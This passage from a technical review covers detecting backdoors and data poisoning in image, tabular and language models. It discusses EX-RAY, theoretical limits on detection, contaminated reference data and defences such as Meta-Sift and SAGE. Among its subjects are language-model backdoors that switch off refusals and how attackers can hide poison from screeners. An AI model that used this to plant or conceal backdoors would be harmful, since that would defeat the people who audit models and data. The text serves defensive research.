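| Round 4, polygons (143, 504) | 4% | 27% | 70% | 11% |
| Round 4, filters (361, 504) | 8% | 33% | 75% | 9% |

Liu and colleagues report that EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of false alarms and raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points across tests that included a small set of ImageNet models. They call the increase in missed detections small, but EX-RAY discarded up to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. It is still worth using when most models are clean. For round 2 polygons, it raised the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate from 2.3 to about 21. The starting false alarm rates were high partly because the researchers let ABS search for large triggers to make the test harder for EX-RAY.

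Liu and colleagues also tried attributions for the same task. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attributions for target images and for triggered victim images, then measured how similar the activations of the shared neurons were. On round 2 polygons, this method with DeepLIFT attributions raised 11 false alarms compared with EX-RAY's 19, but it caught 152 backdoored models compared with 198. On round 2 filters, the two were almost equally accurate (86.9% and 87.4%). They explain that attributions identify what matters for one class, while this task requires knowing what distinguishes two classes.

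EX-RAY's failures fit the indistinguishability argument. In one backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon, and the victim and target classes were road signs that differed mainly in border colour, red or white. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural because it shared the colour that separated the classes. An attacker could choose such a trigger deliberately. In a clean model with two very similar signs, almost any small change altered the model's prediction, and EX-RAY misclassified an arbitrary pattern as planted.

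EX-RAY also depends on clean reference images from each class. In the example of cats with hats, a hat would look foreign to the cat class if the reference images contained no hats. But if those images came from the poisoned dataset, hats could appear among the normal differences between cats and dogs, and EX-RAY might classify the trigger as a natural feature.

How hard a trigger is to remove might also help show whether it was planted. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers a scanner had found, then measured how large a new trigger had to be to work. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones, which suggests natural ones are harder to remove. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, and Tao and colleagues report that retraining can remove natural backdoors with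 less than 2% loss of accuracy.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that analyse computer code, instead treats a feature as suspicious when the model relies on it far more than the wider evidence justifies, even if the feature is relevant to the task. For the employer's referral code, a lender could compare the model's reliance on the code with the workers' actual repayment record, provided that record is trustworthy. According to the study, it is not always clear whether a feature is suspicious, since one feature can both carry relevant information and reflect a bias in the training data.

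### "Respond Spanish:" and the attacker's intent

The problem is more obvious in language models because they are meant to change their behaviour in response to particular words. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The phrase works like a trigger, but they don't count it as a threat because it isn't malicious. They conclude that searching for arbitrary backdoors would raise many false alarms, and that a defender must know the attacker's objective.

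A screener could test a suspected trigger by rewording it, without knowing anyone's intent. If "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish because of what the phrase means, "Please answer in Spanish" should work too. When a meaningless string switches off a model's refusals, its meaning can't explain the response, and a reworded version would probably do nothing. But an attacker can also train a model to respond to a trigger's meaning, such as any mention of a politician, and that trigger would survive rewording. Whether the response is acceptable then depends on what the developer and users want the model to do.

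Haselhorst and colleagues ranked suspicious prompts by comparison with an anchor model, without training data or knowledge of the backdoor's objective. Hughes and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that a well-made backdoor can't be found without knowing its objective. Their claim also assumes that the defender has no training data. They found it easy to tell that something about their own backdoored models was odd, but hard to identify the trigger.

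Knowing the objective limits the search to harmful behaviour, which rules out the Spanish instruction, but it may not identify what the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues tested models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. They tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens, and found many that produced the same behaviour. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the candidates. A search that follows the model's gradients found generic jailbreaks (prompts that bypass refusals) but never the planted trigger. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

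These other tokens resemble natural backdoors, since they have the same effect and nobody chose them as triggers. They may not be entirely natural, because Hughes and colleagues found that planting a backdoor also made the models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. A defender who wants to prevent harmful answers has reason to block every token that has this effect. To show that someone planted one, an investigator needs evidence about how the model came to be trained that way. For the loan table, the investigator could check whether the 250 borrowers exist and whether the bank received their payments.

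## The limits set by knowledge of the clean distribution

A screener who has only the data, and can't check, for example, whether the borrowers in it exist, needs to know what untampered data looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that some such knowledge is necessary. Pichler and colleagues proved that even a screener who knows the clean distribution exactly can't reliably detect every kind of poisoning unless the number of training rows is large compared with the square root of the number of values a row could take. For images, that would require an impossibly large dataset.

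### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

Let $P_0$ be the clean distribution over rows, including their labels, and let $P_b$ be the distribution of the attacker's poisoned rows. The attacker replaces each clean row with a poisoned one with probability $\gamma$, so the tampered training data follows the mixture

$$P_1 = (1-\gamma)P_0 + \gamma P_b$$

The screener has to decide whether $N$ independent rows came from $P_0$ or from $P_1$. The difficulty depends on how much $P_0$ and $P_b$ differ, which Pichler and colleagues measure by total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of rows. When a row has finitely many possible values, it equals

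$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_0(x) - P_b(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same row. For example, suppose a row contains only a referral code. Codes A, B and C have probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% in clean rows, and 0%, 20% and 80% in poisoned rows. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, $(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6$. The remaining 0.4 is the overlap between the two distributions. If the attacker replaces 10% of the rows, the distance between $P_0$ and the mixture $P_1$ is a tenth as large, 0.06.

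The risk of a detector is the average of its two error rates:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{false alarm rate}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{missed detection rate})$$

Flagging every dataset gives a risk of 0.5, as does flagging none or tossing a coin. A risk of 0.1 means each error rate is at most 20%. Pichler and colleagues require a detector to keep its risk at or below a chosen level $\alpha$ for every allowed pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$, so a low average risk over typical attacks isn't enough.

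The task in this formulation is to detect whether someone poisoned the training data, whether or not the model learned the trigger. Failing to flag an unsuccessful attack therefore counts as a missed detection. The formulation does not cover backdoors that an attacker plants by editing a model's parameters.

### Four levels of knowledge

Pichler and colleagues distinguish four types of detector by the information available to the screener.

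| Type | What the screener has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finished model and some clean samples | Checking a downloaded model |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples | Checking a table against reference data |
| 2 | The training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$ | Checking a table with unlimited reference data |
| 3 | The training data and exact knowledge of both $P_0$ and $P_b$ | Looking for one fully specified attack |

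Going down the table never makes the task harder. A screener with the training data can train the model, and one who knows $P_0$ can generate any number of clean samples. So if a screener who has the training data and knows $P_0$ can't achieve a given risk, neither can one who has only a finished model and a clean sample.

A detector that computes importance statistics from a finished model and clean samples is type 0. A different attribution method or summary may use that information better, but it can't add to it. Comparing the model with clean control models adds no information either if the screener trains the controls on the same clean samples. A detector that computes attributions for the training rows is type 1, because the screener has access to those rows.

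### Knowing the attack as well

A screener who knows both distributions can calculate how probable the dataset is under $P_0$ and under $P_1$, and flag it if $P_1$ makes it at least as probable. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule has a lower risk. Pichler and colleagues show that even this ideal rule has a risk of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

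Here $\gamma N$ is the expected number of poisoned rows. A risk of 0.1 requires $\gamma N$ times the distance to be at least 0.8. In the referral code example, with 10% poisoned rows, the dataset needs at least 14 rows.

The formula also shows why the theory needs a minimum distance between the two distributions. Suppose clean rows are equally likely to take any of a million values, and poisoned rows any of the same values except one. The distance is then one in a million, and no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only pairs of distributions with a distance of at least $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest overlap they allow.

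A small $\beta$ should make detection easy. With $\beta = 0.001$ and every row poisoned, a screener who knows both distributions needs only one row to reach a risk of 0.05%.

### Hiding poison among ordinary values

The result changes drastically when the screener knows $P_0$ but not $P_b$. Let $K$ be the number of possible values of a row. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector can keep its risk at or below $\alpha$ for all allowed pairs only if

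$$N \geq \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta K - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

For large $K$ and a risk of 0.1, this is approximately $\sqrt{1.6\,\beta K}$. If a row has a trillion possible values and $\beta = 0.001$, the screener needs at least 40,000 rows. If $K$ is infinite and the distributions may overlap, no finite dataset is large enough. For any detector, there is a clean distribution and an attack for which it does no better than random guessing.

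In the proof, all $K$ values are equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks a list of $L = \beta K$ values at random and makes each poisoned row a copy of a random entry on the list. The list covers at most a share $\beta$ of all the values, so the distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned rows is at least $1 - \beta$. But the screener doesn't have the list, and any value on it could also appear in clean data.

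The only clue is repetition. Draws from a short list start to repeat sooner than draws from all $K$ values, just as two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. Repeats become likely when the number of draws is around the square root of the length of the list. Until the attacker uses some entry twice, the poisoned dataset follows exactly the same distribution as a clean one. Pichler and colleagues use this to show that, averaged over all possible lists, the risk of any detector is at least

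$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{-N^2}{L - N}\right)$$

With a trillion possible values, the list has a billion entries, and the average risk with 1,000 rows is at least 0.4995. At least one list must give the screener a risk at least as high as the average. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the screener uses, because a random list works on average against any detector.

The amount of reference data doesn't appear in the bound, since the screener knows $P_0$ exactly. The poisoned fraction doesn't appear either, because the proof holds even if every row is poisoned. If only 1% of rows are poisoned, repeated draws from the list have to occur within that 1%, so by the same argument the required dataset is about 100 times larger.

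### The bound for familiar datasets

Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several public datasets, with a risk of 0.1 and an overlap of at most 0.001. Iris contains measurements of flowers, Heart Disease contains patient records, Adult contains census records, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. For the tabular datasets, they multiplied the numbers of categories in each column. For images, they counted every possible combination of pixel values. The table's last column gives the number of rows or training images in the commonly used version of each dataset.

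| Dataset | Possible values of a row or image | Minimum size for detection | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | $10^{6.35}$ | $10^{1}$ | 150 |
| Heart Disease | $10^{13.51}$ | $10^{5}$ | 303 |
| Adult | $10^{21.86}$ | $10^{9}$ | 48,842 |
| MNIST | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | $256^{3072}$ | $10^{3697}$ | 50,000 |

The published minimums are rounded down to a power of ten. The formula gives about 60 rows for Iris, 230,000 for Heart Disease and 3.4 billion for Adult. Of the five datasets, only Iris is large enough. Adult would need about 70,000 times as many rows as it has, and no image dataset could come close to its bound.

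Iris meets only a necessary condition for a universal detector, so the theorem neither rules out nor guarantees one for a table of that size.

### When detection is guaranteed

Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result. A screener who has the training data and knows $P_0$ can achieve a risk of at most $\alpha$ for every allowed pair if

$$\alpha > 2K\exp\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{K^2}\right)$$

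The detector counts how often each value occurs and measures the total variation distance between these frequencies and $P_0$. It flags the dataset if the distance is at least $\gamma(1-\beta)/2$, half the smallest distance the attack could produce between $P_0$ and $P_1$. The screener therefore has to assume a minimum poisoned fraction, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who poisons less.

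Suppose a row has 10 possible values, 10% of rows are poisoned, and clean and poisoned rows never share a value. For a risk of 0.1, the condition becomes

$$N > \frac{K^2 \ln(2K/\alpha)}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2} = \frac{100 \times \ln 200}{2 \times 0.01} \approx 26{,}500$$

If 1% of rows are poisoned, the required size rises to about 2.65 million. It grows with $1/\gamma^2$ because detecting a smaller shift requires more accurate frequencies. Between these two cases, the expected number of poisoned rows rises from 2,650 to 26,500. This makes the method poorly suited to detecting backdoors like those Souly and colleagues planted in language models, where the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed as the training set grew.

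These figures are sufficient but far from necessary in this example. Since the distributions don't overlap, a screener who knows $P_0$ can flag the dataset if any row has a value that clean rows never have. This rule raises no false alarms, and it misses the attack only if the dataset contains no poisoned rows. Its risk is $(1-\gamma)^N/2$, which falls below 0.1 with 16 rows at 10% poisoning and with 161 rows at 1%. For example, the rule would catch a referral code that no real applicant could have. Comparing all the frequencies becomes useful when poisoned rows also take values that occur in clean data.

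For Iris, with 10% of rows poisoned and the overlap used in the table, the first theorem implies that a universal detector needs at least about 60 rows, while the second guarantees detection only with about $4 \times 10^{15}$. Neither theorem determines whether a universal detector exists for sizes in between.

### Restricted attacks and structured data

Pichler and colleagues call the search for a universal detector "an exercise in futility". Their theorem supports this for detectors that must work against every allowed pair, but they acknowledge that detection can succeed in specific situations.

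Restricting the attack can make detection much easier. Suppose a table has 14 columns with 10 possible values each, so there are $10^{14}$ possible rows. If the attacker poisons 10% of the rows, and poisoned and clean rows may overlap by as much as 50%, a detector for all such attacks needs at least 9 million rows. Now suppose the screener can assume that the attack shows up in a single column, where poisoned and clean rows overlap by at most 50%. The screener can compare the frequencies in each column separately and divide the permitted error among the 14 comparisons. By the positive theorem, about 159,000 rows are then enough. This lower number depends on the single-column assumption. A trigger that combines ordinary values from several columns, like those Pleiter and colleagues built, might hardly change the frequencies in any one of them.

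Real data also has structure that the data in the proof lacks. Almost all of the $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-10 images are random static, and only a tiny fraction are photographs. In the proof's clean distribution, every combination of features and label is equally likely, so a model has nothing to learn. The poisoned rows share no trigger or target label and would not give an attacker a useful backdoor. The theorem covers them because it requires only that $P_b$ be far from $P_0$. It therefore doesn't show that a working backdoor in realistic data can be hidden equally well.

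A fixed statistic can miss any poisoning that doesn't change it. Pichler and colleagues argue that a defence should work even when the attacker has read about it, and that its designers should state what they assume about the data or the attack.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes an authority that tests a provider's model using a pool of reference models. The paper acknowledges that its experiments could not cover the open-ended set of backdoor distributions available to an attacker. In Khilar's experiments, a statistic computed from model weights flagged every backdoor. The scores were at least 2.2 times the threshold on SmolLM2, the language model used to develop the method, but as low as 1.34 times the threshold on Qwen, and the Qwen threshold came from a single clean model.

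False alarms are easier to control than missed detections. *IDEA* (2026), which screens the actions of AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses split-conformal calibration to set its threshold from the ranked scores of clean examples. The earlier comparison with 19 clean control models is similar. Split-conformal calibration limits false alarms equally well when the score is useless, so it does not protect against missed detections.

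### The link to out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs that don't come from the training distribution, such as a photograph of a truck given to a model trained on X-rays. The detector learns only from normal examples and has to recognize abnormal ones it has never seen. Checking a dataset against clean samples is the same kind of problem if one treats the whole dataset as a single input.

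Pichler and colleagues call such a task learnable if one algorithm, given enough clean examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every allowed pair of distributions. The number of clean examples may be large, but the same number has to be enough for all the pairs. They prove that out-of-distribution detection on whole datasets is learnable exactly when a screener who has the training data and enough clean samples, but doesn't know the attack, can do nearly as well as one who knows both $P_0$ and $P_b$.

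This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because learnability depends on which pairs of clean distribution and attack are allowed. Learnability requires a single rule that is nearly optimal against every attack that could accompany a given clean distribution. No rule meets this requirement for the secret lists, since the best rule against one list is useless against most others.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the earlier theory that Pichler and colleagues used. They show that no algorithm works for all distributions, partly because clean and abnormal cases can overlap. Suppose 1% of clean rows and all poisoned rows have referral code 417. If half of the rows are poisoned, a screener should flag every row with the code. If one row in 10,000 is poisoned, about 99% of the rows with the code are clean. A sample of clean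 rows doesn't show what share of all rows is poisoned, so the screener can't learn the best rule from it. Pichler and colleagues avoid this particular problem by fixing the share of abnormal cases at half.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when clean and abnormal inputs never overlap, detection with a fully connected neural network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that learnability in this sense doesn't guarantee success with a realistic amount of reference data. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations call for different algorithms.

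In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition by letting the required number of clean examples depend on the distribution. Detection remains impossible in general, even without overlap, because any finite sample fits infinitely many clean distributions, and a value that is normal under one may be abnormal under another. Rejecting every uncertain input will raise many false alarms, while accepting them all will let abnormal inputs through.

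However, they prove that detection becomes learnable if clean and abnormal inputs are separated by a known minimum distance. The screener accepts every input within that distance of a clean example and rejects the rest. In the earlier loan example, clean values of $x$ ran from 0 to 3 and the trigger was 5. A screener that accepted anything within 1 of a clean example would always reject the trigger, and three examples at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would cover the whole normal range. With many columns, covering the normal range could take far more examples, unless the clean data occupies only a small part of that range.

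Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is also learnable without a known gap if the clean and abnormal inputs don't overlap and the density of either group is smooth, meaning it changes only gradually. Smoothness leaves little probability close to the border between the groups. Under either the gap or the smoothness condition, a fixed number of clean examples is enough for all the allowed distributions if the clean data also lies within a region of known maximum size.

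It may also not be enough to assume that the clean inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two clean inputs is also clean. Under this assumption, the screener could accept everything inside the shape that the clean examples span. But if nearly all clean inputs lie on the edge of a circle and a few lie inside it, the shape spanned by any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so almost all new clean inputs fall just outside the shape. Also assuming that the clean distribution has a density removes this difficulty, because the edge then has zero probability, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all such distributions.

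The results that rule out overlap apply directly to single rows or to inputs at run time, but not to whole datasets, because a tampered table still consists mostly of clean rows and could by chance contain no poisoned ones. A screener could instead test each row and flag the table if any row fails. But to keep the chance of flagging a clean table of 25,000 rows below 10%, the false alarm rate per row would have to be at most about 4 in a million. By the earlier rule of $3/n$, confirming that rate would take about 750,000 clean rows with no false alarms.

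## Choosing and checking clean reference data

The type 2 detector of Pichler and colleagues has access to the exact clean distribution. People who screen real tabular data have only partial knowledge of it, and different kinds of knowledge prevent different errors. The table orders these kinds from the most direct evidence of what clean data looks like to no evidence at all.

| Reference knowledge | Example for the loan table | Errors it can prevent | Errors that remain |
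|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples | Past loans that someone has checked against bank records | False alarms on ordinary rows | Missed detections of poison that scores like clean rows |
| Clean control models | Models trained on those checked loans | False alarms on natural features that clean models also rely on | Missed detections when poisoning changes a statistic less than chance does |
| An expert's knowledge of plausible features | A list of valid referral codes, and the fact that one employer repays its workers' loans | Missed detections of impossible values, and false alarms on features with a known explanation | Missed detections of triggers made of ordinary values |
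| Assumptions about the attack | "All poisoned rows are marked 'repaid'" | Missed detections of attacks that fit the assumption | Missed detections of other attacks, and false alarms on clean rows that fit it |

Control models need trusted examples to train on, so errors in the examples carry over to the models. An expert's knowledge comes from outside the data, so an attacker can't change it by adding rows.

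### How the background fixes a SHAP value

The background data affect a linear model's SHAP values, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, only through the mean $\bar{x}_j$. Suppose income has a weight of 2 and a true mean of 0 on a standardized scale, but the background mean is 0.5. Every income attribution is then too low by 1. An applicant with an income of 0.3 should have an attribution of 0.6 but instead gets $2 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.4$, so income appears to have hurt the applicant when it actually helped.

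This error does not affect some importance statistics. The difference in mean attribution between two branches stays the same because the shift affects both equally. But the mean absolute attribution rises from 1.60 to 1.79 for a normally distributed feature with standard deviation 1.

In a nonlinear model the shift can vary from row to row. If $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the two features are uncorrelated in the background, then

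$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - \bar{x}_1)(x_2 + \bar{x}_2)$$

An error of 0.5 in $\bar{x}_1$ changes this attribution by 0.5 in a row where $x_2 + \bar{x}_2 = 2$, and by 2.5 in a row where the sum is 10. Comparing groups no longer removes the error if the groups differ in $x_2$.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Conditional SHAP depends on the reference data even more, because it uses that data to estimate what each known value implies about the unknown ones. In the earlier campaign example, it credited a column the model ignored. Mohseni and colleagues prove that even the sign of such credit can depend on the reference data. Suppose a model's output is $g(B)$, where $B$ is income, and the table also records the branch $R$, which the model ignores. With two features there are two orders. If income comes first, it settles the output and the branch adds nothing. If the branch comes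 first, it changes the expected output from the overall average to the average for that branch. The branch's SHAP value is therefore

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

If applicants at this branch score 1 above average in the reference data, the branch gets an attribution of $+0.5$. If they score 1 below average in a different reference set, the branch gets $-0.5$ for the same model and applicant. Mohseni and colleagues also measured strong dependence between groups of features in three malware datasets, so the conditions for misplaced credit are common there. Their experiments don't include a reversal, though.

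A small reference set makes this problem worse. If only 10 of its 1,000 rows come from the branch, the branch average is computed from just those 10. When $g(B)$ has a standard deviation of 1, the branch would typically get an attribution of about 0.16, positive or negative, by chance, even if branch and income were unrelated.

The background method is therefore the safer choice for a screener who wants to know what a model uses.

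### Benign traffic as the background

A background can contain all the data or only part of it. Suppose half the records in a network dataset are malicious, and a feature with weight 2 averages 0 in benign traffic and 5 in malicious traffic. The feature's attribution for a typical benign record is $2 \times (0 - 2.5) = -5$ with a mixed background and zero with a benign one. A large attribution against the benign background therefore indicates a departure from normal traffic.

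*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses benign training records as the SHAP background and combines them with expert rules about valid traffic. For example, TCP-only flags must be zero in other protocols, and the maximum packet length can't be below the mean. In the version of SHAP that works with any model, the method repairs filled-in records that break a rule before querying the model. In the faster versions for trees and neural networks, it changes only the background.

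They prove that if every query obeys the rules, two models that behave identically on valid records get identical attributions. This prevents behaviour on impossible traffic from misleading an analyst, but it can also remove evidence of a backdoor. In the earlier example, two features never both equal 1 in clean rows, and a rule against that combination would erase the trace of the backdoor. The screener should therefore apply the same rules to the training rows and incoming records, and examine any that break them.

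The study tested explanation quality on four intrusion-detection datasets and did not test poisoning. For SHAP on a neural network, the correlation between attributions and the effect of replacing important features with their averages was 0.63 with the standard settings and 0.62 with the new ones. The experiments don't separate the effect of the benign background from the effect of the repairs.

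El-Mahmoud and colleagues gave two gradient-based methods the same kind of reference, a real training record near the decision threshold. On three of the four datasets, the two methods ranked the features almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.91, while the average correlation over all pairs of methods and models was only 0.26 to 0.31. Some of the agreement is because both methods explained the same network, but a screener still shouldn't count methods with a shared reference as independent evidence.

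### One poisoned row in the reference set

A clean-label attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless puts the poison in benign-labelled rows, which are also where a screener would look for a benign background. Poison in the background hardly changes the attributions. In the linear loan model, a background with 1% triggered rows lowers the trigger's attribution only from 8 to 7.92.

Contamination does far more damage when the reference data also sets the threshold. Suppose the screener flags a row if any feature's attribution exceeds the largest value that feature has in the reference set. With clean reference rows, the trigger feature's largest value is about zero, so the screener flags every poisoned row. If one triggered row gets in, the largest value becomes the trigger's attribution. All the poisoned rows have that same value, so none exceeds it and the screener misses them all.

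A less extreme threshold tolerates some contamination. If a screener uses the sixth-largest value from 1,000 reference rows, up to five of those rows can contain the trigger and the screener can still detect other triggered rows. But for an ordinary feature, a new clean row exceeds this threshold about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a threshold set at the largest value.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the same problem in five published defences, none of which uses attributions. The frequency detector checks an image's frequency content for traces of a trigger. MNTD trains clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. Neural Cleanse, which the paper uses for repair, and I-BAU retrain a backdoored model so that it stops responding to its trigger. MW-Net uses trusted images to reduce the influence of wrongly labelled ones.

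| Defence | Reference images | Measure | Clean reference | Poisoned images added | Contaminated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 10 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 30 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 8 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 | 81.8% |

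A single poisoned image defeated the frequency detector, presumably because the detector learned to treat the trigger as normal. The published figures show dramatic deterioration with less than 1% poison only for I-BAU, although the abstract claims it for all five defences. The contamination was exactly 1% for two of the others, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net, which still did better than no defence (70.0%).

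Poisoned reference data can undermine detection methods that rely on clean control models. MNTD trained 256 supposedly clean models on its reference images. When Zeng and colleagues drew those images at random from data with 5% poison, the AUC was 0.47 for one attack and 0.50 for another, no better than guessing. With clean images, it was above 0.99 for both.

A random reference set is more likely to contain poison when a larger share of the dataset is poisoned. A sample of 100 from a dataset with 5% poison contains at least one poisoned example more than 99% of the time. For a sample of the same size from the larger loan table, where 250 of 2.5 million rows are poisoned, the chance is about 1%. Random sampling is therefore safest against sparse poisoning, which is the hardest kind to detect with importance statistics.

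### Selecting a clean subset

Human inspection reduces contamination only for some attacks. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of images with only a false label and 11% of those with both a trigger and a false label. When the attack changed the image but left the label correct, they missed more than 86%. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

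If that last rate applies to every type of attack, a reference set of images approved by inspection would still be about 1.3% poisoned when the attack pairs triggers with false labels. It would be about 9.5% poisoned for clean-label attacks, barely below the original 10%.

Existing automatic methods were unreliable too. Zeng and colleagues used five outlier-scoring methods to select the images that looked least suspicious. Each method selected more poisoned images than random selection would have on at least one CIFAR-10 attack. In the worst case, all 100 images that a method selected from the target class were poisoned.

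Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. It looks for a subset $B$ of the dataset such that a model trained on $B$ has the highest possible loss on everything else:

$$\max_B \sum_{z \notin B} L(\theta_B, z)$$

where $\theta_B$ is the model trained on $B$ and $L$ is its loss on example $z$. The subset has to contain most of the data and equal numbers from each class. Suppose a model trained on clean images has an average loss of 4 on poisoned images and 0.3 on new clean ones. Leaving out 100 poisoned images adds 400 to the sum, while leaving out 100 clean ones adds only 30, so the best split leaves out the poison.

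Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, because trying every split would be impossible. A small network calculates the weights from the losses, and Meta-Sift alternates between training this network and training the classifier. It repeats the process several times, scores randomly altered copies of each image, and averages the weights. The images with the highest weights in each class become the reference set.

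On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned images among them in all three runs for each of the twelve attacks. Eight of these attacks poisoned only one class, so at most 100 of the 1,000 images could have been poisoned. In one test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of poisoned images with a reference set from Meta-Sift, 89.3% with a clean one and 44.9% with a random one.

Purity declined as the selected set grew. On a dataset of 39,000 road signs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had changed only the labels, but about 2,000 with high precision when the attacker had changed only the images. This fits the method's assumption. In the clean-label version of the loan attack, the poisoned rows describe real customers who repaid, so a model trained on clean rows would probably predict them with low loss, and Meta-Sift might select them.

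A reference set selected for low suspicion may also omit legitimate but unusual cases. For example, if workers whose employer repays their loans look hard to predict, the method could leave them out. The reference set would be clean, but a screener who used it might flag all of those workers.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples

A reference set of clean examples shows only what is normal, so a detector that relies on it alone must treat any departure from it as suspicious. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) adds examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. For CIFAR-10, it uses 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

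SAGE computes no attributions. It compares images in a representation learned from a separate image collection, and gives each unverified image $i$ the score

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $j$ runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim is the cosine similarity of the representations. The constant $\tau$ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

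Suppose $\tau = 13$ and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to both poisoned examples and 0.2 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts about 49 times as much as a clean one, and the score is $98.8/118.8 = 0.83$.

The main tests used three kinds of clean-label attack designed to make a model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images. SAGE caught 480 to 500 of them on average, so it missed at most 4%. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, so 272 to 506 of the removed images (up to half) were clean. That is a false alarm rate of 0.5% to 1.0%. Elsewhere the paper reports only 180 to 220 clean removals for some of the same attacks and doesn't explain the difference.

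How well the verified images covered the clean classes made a large difference. When Han and colleagues chose these images at random instead of evenly across classes, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. A screener who can verify only a limited number of examples should therefore draw them from the different kinds of legitimate data.

SAGE did less well in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught 126 of 250 poisoned images, though it removed only 61 of nearly 100,000 clean ones. For four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

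Han and colleagues also tried Meta-Sift as a filter, but deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. Meta-Sift was not built for that task, and a ranking can reliably put clean images at the top without putting the poisoned ones at the bottom.

The two verified poisoned images may be the hardest part to obtain. If 1% of the data is poisoned, even an expert who made no mistakes would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. The expert would then already know that someone had tampered with the data, so SAGE is better suited to cleaning a dataset known to be poisoned than to detecting the poisoning in the first place.

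It also assumes that the verified labels are correct, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when they aren't. The formula suggests that SAGE can tolerate one error. In the example above, if one of the 20 "clean" images is actually poisoned and also has a similarity of 0.5, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.59, and SAGE still removes the image. With two such errors, the score falls to 0.46, and SAGE keeps the image. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, though this would probably make the attack less effective.

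### Replacing trusted data with assumptions

Verification is especially expensive in security, where a specialist must decide whether a file or traffic record is harmless. The clean-label defence in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* therefore uses no verified examples. The same study also tested Selective Amnesia, which makes a network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on trusted data. This method failed when the trusted data was 1% the size of the training set. At 5%, or roughly 7,000 rows, it reduced the attack success rate from about 65% to 30%.

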